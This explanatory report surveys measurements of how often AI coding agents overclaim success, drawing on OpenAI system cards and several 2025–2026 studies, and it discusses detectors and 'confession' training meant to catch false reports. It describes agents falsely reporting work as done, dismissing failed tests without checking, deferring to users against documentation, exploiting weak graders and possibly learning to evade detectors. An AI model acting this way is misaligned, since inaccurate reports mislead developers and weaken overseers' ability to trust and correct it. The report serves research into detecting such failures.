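OpenAI soon began treating newer coding models as High in some risk areas. In September 2025, it treated GPT-5-Codex as High in biology and chemistry but not in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) says that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because the model had passed its warning thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests and the company could not rule out that it had reached High. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

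## How often do coding agents still overclaim, and what catches it?

OpenAI extended codex-1's honesty training when it built GPT-5, released in August 2025. It also changed how it measured honesty, so its later figures are not directly comparable with codex-1's 85%.

### OpenAI's later results

For GPT-5, OpenAI again rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, but with more kinds of obstacles. In the coding tasks, the model might lack network access or face a job too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled tools such as web browsing, or removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

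OpenAI then measured how often a response was deceptive, meaning that it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. On coding tasks, the rate was 17% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 47% for o3, and the GPT-5 model did better on 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle. With a broken browsing tool, the rate was 11% for the GPT-5 model and 61% for o3.

GPT-5's 17% can't be subtracted from 100% and compared with codex-1's 85%, because the 17% counts deceptive responses and the 85% counts correct admissions. Some responses are neither. For example, an agent might stop halfway and list its edits without saying whether the task was possible. The obstacles also differed, and OpenAI gave no score for codex-1 on the new test.

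OpenAI also examined a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate internal set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it found 84% of the deceptive cases. These figures cover general use of the models, so they are weak evidence about coding agents.

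OpenAI's September 2025 addendum for GPT-5-Codex has no section or score on false claims of completion. GPT-5-Codex may well have benefited from GPT-5's honesty training, but the addendum was an obvious place to update the 85% figure.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that the deception rate on impossible coding tasks rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 25.6% for GPT-5.2, while the rate in real traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

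Part of the rise came from tasks that did not match the project the agent was working in, a problem OpenAI had also included in codex-1's training. GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing project from scratch. OpenAI considered this unintended but arguably benign, since the model was attempting the task in good faith. Whether it counts as overclaiming depends on whether the agent tells the user, who may have asked only for a small fix, that it invented the project.

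The results for GPT-6 are better. The coding test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts misleading statements in the model's final response, including false reports of completed actions or checks. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and nearly eight times as often as the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Users can't work out the actual rates from these ratios alone, since a fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. OpenAI also chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products.

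Another test in the same document is closer to everyday use of Codex. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's work with the agent and had both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new final turn for each, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as a typical example of minor misbehaviour, but these totals also include other kinds.

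### What developers encounter

The best evidence from outside the AI companies comes from developers who published logs of their sessions with coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 repositories, covering September 2024 to April 2026.

They looked for breakdowns, which they defined as problems that led a developer to correct the agent or object to what it had done. GPT-5.4 picked out candidates, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

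In 22.58% of the breakdowns, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. That is roughly one misreport for every six sessions, though some sessions had several. Agents more often ignored an explicit instruction or misunderstood what the developer wanted.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns became less frequent, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. That share could have grown without false reports becoming more common, since faulty code's share of breakdowns shrank, leaving a larger share for everything else. Terminal-based agents also became more prominent in the data, and misreporting made up more of their breakdowns (26.66%, against 20.36% for agents in code editors). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

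Their method also misses false reports that the developer believed, which may be the most harmful ones.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* fills some of that gap by checking reports whether or not a user complained. Its researchers took one report from each session they sampled from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used. One researcher compared the reports with the agents' records, and another verified the results. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more.

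The researchers also studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had done real work but overstated what that work had achieved. Only 3.8% misstated what the agent had done or when, the category that would include codex-1's reports of edits it had never made.

In one case, an agent was working on a pull request from an outside contributor. It merged the necessary changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a new branch and reported "Done". But the pull request was tracking a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the repository, so it had not changed. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried again under another branch name, which also failed, before it discovered that it had been pushing to the wrong repository.

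The agent's steps were real and the tests had passed, but "Done" was false because the task was to update that particular pull request, and the agent had not updated it.

Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out a disputed claim. The agent's recorded working time had a median of 5.6 minutes but exceeded half an hour in a tenth of cases.

Neither study measures Codex on its own. Claude models produced 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses for which the model is known. Tang and colleagues included 517 Codex sessions but did not report their results separately. Half of those sessions had only one user message, so developers had little opportunity to object. Both studies also rely on people who chose to publish their logs, who may not be typical of programmers at large companies.

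### Two controlled tests

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on building software features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents could write and run their own tests. The researchers then ran hidden tests and showed the agents neither the tests nor the results.

Agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether their code would pass the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The code passed those hidden tests in 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex CLI, ended a stage with its own tests passing, its code passed the hidden tests 54.5% of the time, slightly below its rate across all stages.

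Much of this comes from errors carried forward from earlier stages. When an agent had passed the previous stage and its own tests passed on the current one, the hidden tests also passed 71.3% of the time. When it had failed the previous stage but its own tests passed on the current one, the hidden tests passed only 24.5% of the time. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

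The benchmark does not directly measure overclaiming, since an agent can truthfully report that its own tests passed. It overclaims if it then says that the feature works. But Wang and colleagues found that agents often made unsupported claims about failed tests. In 367 stages, the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of these the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. It had checked by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of the 321.

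*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) found more reassuring results with smaller tasks. Each task offered a proper solution and a shortcut that only looked finished. Parikh tested 14 combinations of model and agent software. In 12 runs, most of them never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, but Codex CLI did so twice.

Twelve runs are too few to establish a failure rate. An agent that failed in two of 12 could have a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 45%, and even one that never failed could have a true rate of 20%. In a related test, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex CLI went along with the user in all six replies and never mentioned the contradiction.

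### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 coding test | Deceptive responses | Coding tasks with planted obstacles | 17% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 monitoring | Responses flagged as deceptive | Responses in representative conversations | 2.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work | Breakdowns visible in developers' objections | 22.58% |
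| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.24% |
| Wang and colleagues | Stages that failed hidden tests | Stages where the agent's own tests passed | 47.3% |
| Parikh | Shortcuts reported as finished work | Codex CLI runs | 2 of 12 |

Measured rates of overclaiming depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Researchers studying failure often make the task impossible, which gives the agent many more chances to hide a problem than normal work would. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, asked 11 models to answer questions about a file after disabling the tools for reading it. GPT-4.1 did best, failing to mention the problem 27.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for Kimi K2. These were not coding tasks, and the rates are unlikely to be as high when the tools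 work.

The definition of overclaiming matters just as much. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs of deception in a model's reasoning, so it is better suited to catching knowingly misleading answers than mistaken ones. The researchers who checked the 435 work reports asked only whether the records supported each claim, so a mistake about which branch to use counted as much as a lie. A model could therefore have a deception rate of 2% and still write unreliable reports.

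A longer report also has more chances to contain an error. The researchers could settle 2,356 claims in 409 of the sampled reports, or nearly six per report. Based on their published detection scores, about 484 of these claims were unfaithful. That is roughly 21% of claims, compared with 37% of reports. The 37% is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to trust a whole report.

The 69.3% figure is a share of the claims that users had challenged and agents had conceded, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstate success in general.

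### What catches a false claim

Hidden tests are the strongest check on whether code works, because the agent cannot tailor its code to them. But someone has to write them, and they detect only the failures that person anticipated. They also don't check whether the agent's report is true. In the pull request case, the code would have passed even perfect hidden tests, because the code was fine and only its destination was wrong.

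A more direct approach is to compare the agent's report with its logs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* presents FaithDetector, a tool built with GPT-6 Astra that picks out the claims in a report, looks for evidence in the logs, and gives a reason for each judgement. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button instead.

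FaithDetector caught about 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims, a recall of 86.98%, and raised about 42 false alarms, or roughly one for every ten reports. Its precision was 90.93%, meaning that about nine in ten of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 59.71% of them and raised more false alarms.

That is good enough to help a human reviewer, but the scores may be somewhat too high because the same team defined the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector. The team acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors. A detector also can't find what the logs don't contain, so it could catch the misdirected "Done" only if the agent had at some point looked up which branch the pull request was tracking.

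AI developers could also use such a detector as a grader in training, which would address the weakness that probably led codex-1 to overclaim. The researchers warn that an agent might then learn to evade the detector, and that rewarding only the absence of false claims would favour reports that say very little. They suggest testing whether a grader prefers an accurate report to an overstated one and an excessively cautious one about the same work.

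In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI describes another approach it has tried. After a model answers, it receives a further instruction to write a "confession" that lists what the user and the rules required, assesses whether it complied, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the original answer.

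Rewarding confessions separately from answers removes the conflict between honesty and reward that encouraged false claims in ordinary training. A model that has cheated on a task can keep whatever reward it got for the answer and earn more by admitting what it did. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

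OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all responses, including those where the model had nothing to confess. The model would therefore have concealed about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

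OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, and the experiments were small. OpenAI found that when a confession missed something, the model was usually confused or unaware of its mistake. This is a major limitation for coding agents, which often do not detect their own failures. For example, an agent that updated the wrong pull request without recognizing the error would not confess to it.
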